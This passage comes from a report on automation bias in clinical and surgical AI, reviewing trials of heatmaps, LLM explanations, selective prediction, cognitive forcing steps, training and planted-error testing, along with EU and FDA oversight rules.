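| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, mostly because participants diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points (95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2). They may therefore have had no effect, or they may have reversed more than half of the loss, but they did not reverse all of it.

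Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to convey. A bright patch over a rib shows that the prediction was based on that area, but a physician who doesn't know how such models work may not see why that should discredit the prediction.

Later experiments with heatmaps have not been much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when heatmaps also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The Milan radiologists followed fewer of the AI's wrong categories with heatmaps, but they had already read every case twice by then.

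Written explanations are easier to understand, though they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with scans. Some radiologists had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Those who saw a step-by-step argument were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

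Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give this little support.

| Format | How often GPT-4 was right | How often radiologists gave its wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | 63% to 80% |
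| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right from those in which it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw the full argument accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none of it. Part of their advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant among the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

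The ranked list had the worst result, which is surprising because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. GPT-4 made errors on different cases in each format, so the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists may have been unusually convincing. Still, designers can't safely assume that a list of alternatives will make people more careful.

Links to sources also both help and mislead clinicians by making an answer seem supported. Physicians using CORA, the system that displays passages from medical texts, had good reason to look for a supporting passage. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 93% of the questions where at least one passage supported its answer and on 66% of the others. When physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they took its answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. But passages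 that seemed to support CORA's wrong answers also persuaded physicians to give up correct ones.

These mixed results may depend on how much work an explanation saves. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An overlay that showed the two landmarks it had used to draw a cutting line might meet that condition, since a surgeon could check both at a glance, but a heatmap probably would not.

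### A warning from other models

Software can also warn clinicians about a particular case. The confidence labels in pituitary surgery used the model's own estimate of its reliability, whereas Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Pakistan used ratings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This rating averaged the scores from three language models from different families.

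Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on each. That is roughly half the drop in scores that wrong advice seemed to cause in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

This is one of the better results for any measure, but the planted errors probably inflated it. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for three other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the light could be green beside a wrong answer. The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

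A surgical system could compare several models in the same way, but they would all be analysing the same video, so blood on the lens could cause errors in all of them.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Selective prediction hides advice that is likely to be wrong. Usually, the model gives each output a confidence score, and the software displays only outputs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold hides more wrong advice, but also more advice that would have helped.

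Take clinicians who, as in the earlier break-even example, are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the software shows everything, the number of correct decisions is:

900 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.40 = 850

Now suppose a threshold hides 50 of the wrong outputs and 50 of the right ones, leaving clinicians to judge those 100 cases alone:

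850 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.75 = 860

A stricter threshold might hide 80 wrong outputs and 320 right ones:

580 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.40 + 400 × 0.75 = 830

The stricter threshold hides more wrong outputs but leaves clinicians worse off than if they had seen every output. Hiding outputs helps these clinicians only if more than 30% of the hidden ones are wrong. The share was 50% with the first threshold and 20% with the stricter one.

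The calculation assumes that clinicians who know the AI is withholding its opinion do as well as clinicians who have no AI. Developers usually assume the same when they test such systems in simulation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states, again using cases of respiratory failure. Participants decided whether to give each patient antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

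All participants judged three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software replaced potentially harmful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed the model's predictions for the patient's other possible conditions. This group had to confirm beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

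The researchers used the known diagnoses, not a confidence threshold, to decide which AI predictions to hide. Only about a tenth of the hidden predictions were right, so this filter was much better than a real one is likely to be. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
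| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. In 100 such decisions, half of them about patients who need the treatment, clinicians without AI would miss about 16 treatments and give about 20 unnecessary ones. Seeing the wrong predictions would raise those numbers to about 21 and 28. Withholding the predictions would reduce unnecessary treatments to about 21, but clinicians would still miss about 21 treatments, five or six more than without AI.

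Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing AI prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. This fits the evidence from mammography that readers treat an unmarked film as reassuring. The predictions still on the screen may also have made the other conditions easier to think of.

The comparison with unaided decisions is a little weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because participants always judged the unaided cases first and may have tired by the time they used the AI. The seven-point shortfall in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. If a shortfall of that size is real, it would cut the first threshold's benefit in the example from ten extra correct decisions per 1,000 to three.

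Any threshold for flagging findings also turns a small difference in confidence into a large difference on the screen. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with software that put a red triangle beside any finding with a confidence of at least 60%. Those who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the screen showed the confidence percentage for both.

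*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard. AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would handle the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure. His team had found that uncertain AI advice made radiologists less accurate.

Hiding doubtful output is dangerous in surgical overlays because, if the software removes a doubtful outline of an artery, the bone underneath looks the same as bone classified as safe. The display would need a separate sign for "unable to tell", and the knowledge check in Jabbour's trial suggests that explaining the sign once would not be enough.

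### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 members of the public recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the right ingredient.

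One study compared three designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first, participants chose an answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it, supposedly while the AI processed the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing steps. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing steps. People without any AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing steps reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

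The steps did not improve overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Those averages imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on questions where it was wrong. Participants also found the designs with these steps more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Surgeons' preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which display is safest.

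Results from clinical work since then are mixed. *Who Goes First?* compared 11 veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings immediately with eight who recorded their own first. On the findings experts were most likely to agree about, those who recorded their own first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%, respectively. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording a judgement first added no measurable time.

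However, radiologists who had committed to an answer changed only about 5% of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Deciding first seems to have replaced some overreliance on the AI with underreliance, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups (90% and 91%).

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before or after giving their own. On difficult diagnostic cases, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better at choosing the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored about as well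 as the physicians who used it, so the trial favoured physicians who deferred to it.

Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. The gap was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. Unexpectedly, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, appeared to lean towards what they had written. That would make it less useful as a check.

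Other tests have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had to request the AI's opinion were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically, whether or not it was right. They presumably asked when they were unsure. The foot pedal in the pituitary trial also shows the outline only on request. This keeps the outline out of the way most of the time, but it may not make surgeons more critical of the outline when they call it up.

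Deciding before seeing the AI's guidance is hardest to arrange during continuous dissection. A radiologist has one answer to record, but a surgeon would have to decide again each time she moved the tissue and the best line changed. A 30-second wait at 40 such moments would add 20 minutes to the operation. Hiding the overlay between decisions would also prevent it from showing her a danger she had not thought of, as EUREKA did with injured ureters.

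A more practical version would use a few fixed points, such as before the first cut and before dividing a duct. The surgeon could say aloud where she intends to cut before an assistant switches on the overlay. This would take a few seconds, leave her hands free and give the rest of the team a chance to object. No experiment has tested this approach with wrong overlays.

### Teaching, practice and work without assistance

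There is little evidence that general teaching about AI protects clinicians against wrong advice. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour AI course and still did worse when the advice contained errors, though they might have done even worse without the course.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a much shorter exercise, in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose after they used it, which shows that the chatbot helped on this case but doesn't show that the lecture taught them to spot its mistakes.

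Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians in ways that lectures don't. In the selective-prediction trial, the 78 clinicians who had used such software at work returned to their unaided accuracy of 61% when the software withheld its wrong predictions. Accuracy among the clinicians without this experience fell from 64% unaided to 55%. When the software showed its wrong predictions, accuracy fell by nine percentage points in the experienced group and 12 in the other. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the trial to compare these groups.

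Two papers recommend exposing surgeons to AI guidance that may be wrong during training, but neither tested whether surgeons trained this way catch more errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends simulations in which surgeons lose navigation, receive incorrect prompts or find that the algorithm disagrees with what they see in the patient. Vaishya and Vaish propose testing orthopaedic trainees on cases where the AI and an expert disagree, and asking them what the AI added and where it might be wrong.

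Researchers could run a straightforward experiment by randomly assigning trainees to practise with an overlay that sometimes fails or one that is always right, then testing both groups on new cases with errors that neither group saw in practice. The errors need to be new because trainees who have seen five lines drawn too close to the bile duct may learn to spot only that mistake. The test should also include plenty of correct overlays, since trainees could reject more wrong lines simply by becoming suspicious of everything.

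Regular practice without AI assistance is meant to prevent deskilling, and it would matter most when the system fails. Vaishya and Vaish recommend periodic "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees make decisions unaided. They compare these with American aviation guidance that pilots should keep practising manual flying. Nobody has yet established how much unaided practice clinicians need, or whether it keeps their skills from declining.

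If the software works, unaided practice also deprives patients of its benefit. In the American veterans' study, colonoscopy software raised the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points. If a similar hospital switched it off for one procedure in ten, the average rate would fall by about 0.5 points, so endoscopists would miss adenomas in about one more patient in every 200. Practice on simulators or recorded cases avoids this problem, although it may preserve less of the skill.

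### A checklist for robot faults

*Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a way to prepare surgeons for equipment that fails visibly. In the trial, 31 surgical residents and senior surgeons dealt with simulated faults in a da Vinci Xi surgical robot. One group had a checklist based on the robot's service history and recordings from real operating rooms, and the other used conventional methods.

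The surgeons with the checklist resolved the third fault 43% faster. They also reported a lower workload on most of the scales and more confidence about handling faults in real operations.

Both groups practised on the same kinds of fault, so the trial measured the effect of the checklist rather than of rehearsal. It suggests that a surgeon can manage a technical failure better with a prepared response than by improvising. But in the trial, the surgeon knew that the robot had malfunctioned and only had to work out what to do. When an overlay puts a cutting line in the wrong place, it looks the same as when it is right, so the surgeon has no reason to pick up a checklist.

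### Confirming the position before an irreversible step

Plausible errors may not look wrong, so a check meant to catch them has to begin at a fixed point in the operation. The surgeon confirms the position with a known landmark or a second method before a step she can't reverse. In sinus surgery, she might touch a landmark close to the target with the navigated instrument. In pituitary surgery, she can listen for the carotid artery with a Doppler probe. Before dividing the cystic duct, she can complete the critical view of safety or inject dye and X-ray the bile ducts.

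The second method helps most when it doesn't share the first one's likely errors. A Doppler probe detects flowing blood, so blood on the camera lens is unlikely to affect it the way it could affect the overlay. Using DeepCVS to confirm what GoNoGoNet has coloured green is less reassuring, since both models analyse the same video.

Suppose guidance is dangerously wrong in one operation in 200, and a one-minute check catches 80% of those errors but raises a false doubt in 5% of the other operations. Over 1,000 operations, the check would catch four of the five dangerous errors and raise about 50 false doubts. If each doubt takes five minutes to resolve, the checks and false doubts together would take about 1,250 minutes. That is a little over five hours for each error caught, which few surgeons would consider too long to prevent a torn carotid artery.

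The case for these checks rests on reasoning and on experience with older equipment. In a 2017 warning, the FDA told surgeons to check navigation repeatedly during an operation, but no trial has randomly assigned surgeons to check or not check a wrong AI overlay. A formal requirement to check would not be enough, because a surgeon in a hurry could tick off a landmark check without doing it. Operative notes recorded the critical view of safety about twice as often as the videos showed it.

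### Planting errors before clinical use

Hospitals could learn how surgeons respond to a tool's mistakes before using it on patients, by putting deliberate errors into its output during simulated operations. STITCHES drew this lesson from the gallbladder experiment. Testing the software's accuracy on recorded videos can't replace this, because it leaves out the person who decides whether to follow the software. Jabbour's second trial shows how much that person's response can matter, since even a nearly perfect filter for bad advice changed clinicians' errors in a way that the assumptions used in simulations had ruled out.

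A useful test would include cases without guidance, to measure unaided accuracy, and errors of several sizes, to see which ones surgeons miss. It should also reproduce the system's actual mistakes, including structures it leaves unmarked. A company could then compare two versions of its display before release, and might find that users accept wrong answers much more often when they see an appealing format, like GPT-4's ranked list.

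Realistic error rates are hard to test. If a real overlay is wrong once in 200 times, researchers would need about 12,000 judgements to see 60 responses to errors. Tests therefore use far more errors, which may make surgeons more alert than usual. Showing each surgeon 30 correct overlays and then one wrong one would better reproduce the surprise of a real failure, but would yield only one useful response per surgeon. Collecting 60 responses would then require 60 surgeons instead of 20, which is expensive but feasible for a company that hopes to sell its product to thousands.

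### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The company must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must certify the device, as is the case for most software that would guide a surgeon.

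Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's "digital omnibus", proposed in November 2025 to give companies more time, delays this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law rather than directly through the Act's high-risk requirements.

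Awareness is a modest requirement, since the students in Skitka's simulation often followed their aid even though they knew it could be wrong. Article 14 does not require companies to measure how often users follow wrong output, but a manufacturer could reasonably use a planted-error test to show that its oversight measures work.

American law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so surgical overlays remain under FDA regulation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons for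 a recommendation will catch errors, but the experiments on explanations give good reason to doubt this.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA's main guidance on human-factors testing dates from 2016. It asks companies to identify tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, then watch representative users perform them under realistic conditions. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. That is enough to expose common problems, but if all 15 surgeons rejected a dangerous line on an AI overlay, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%. The guidance does not specifically call for testing users with deliberate errors in AI output, so a company could show that surgeons read its overlay correctly without testing what they do when it is wrong.
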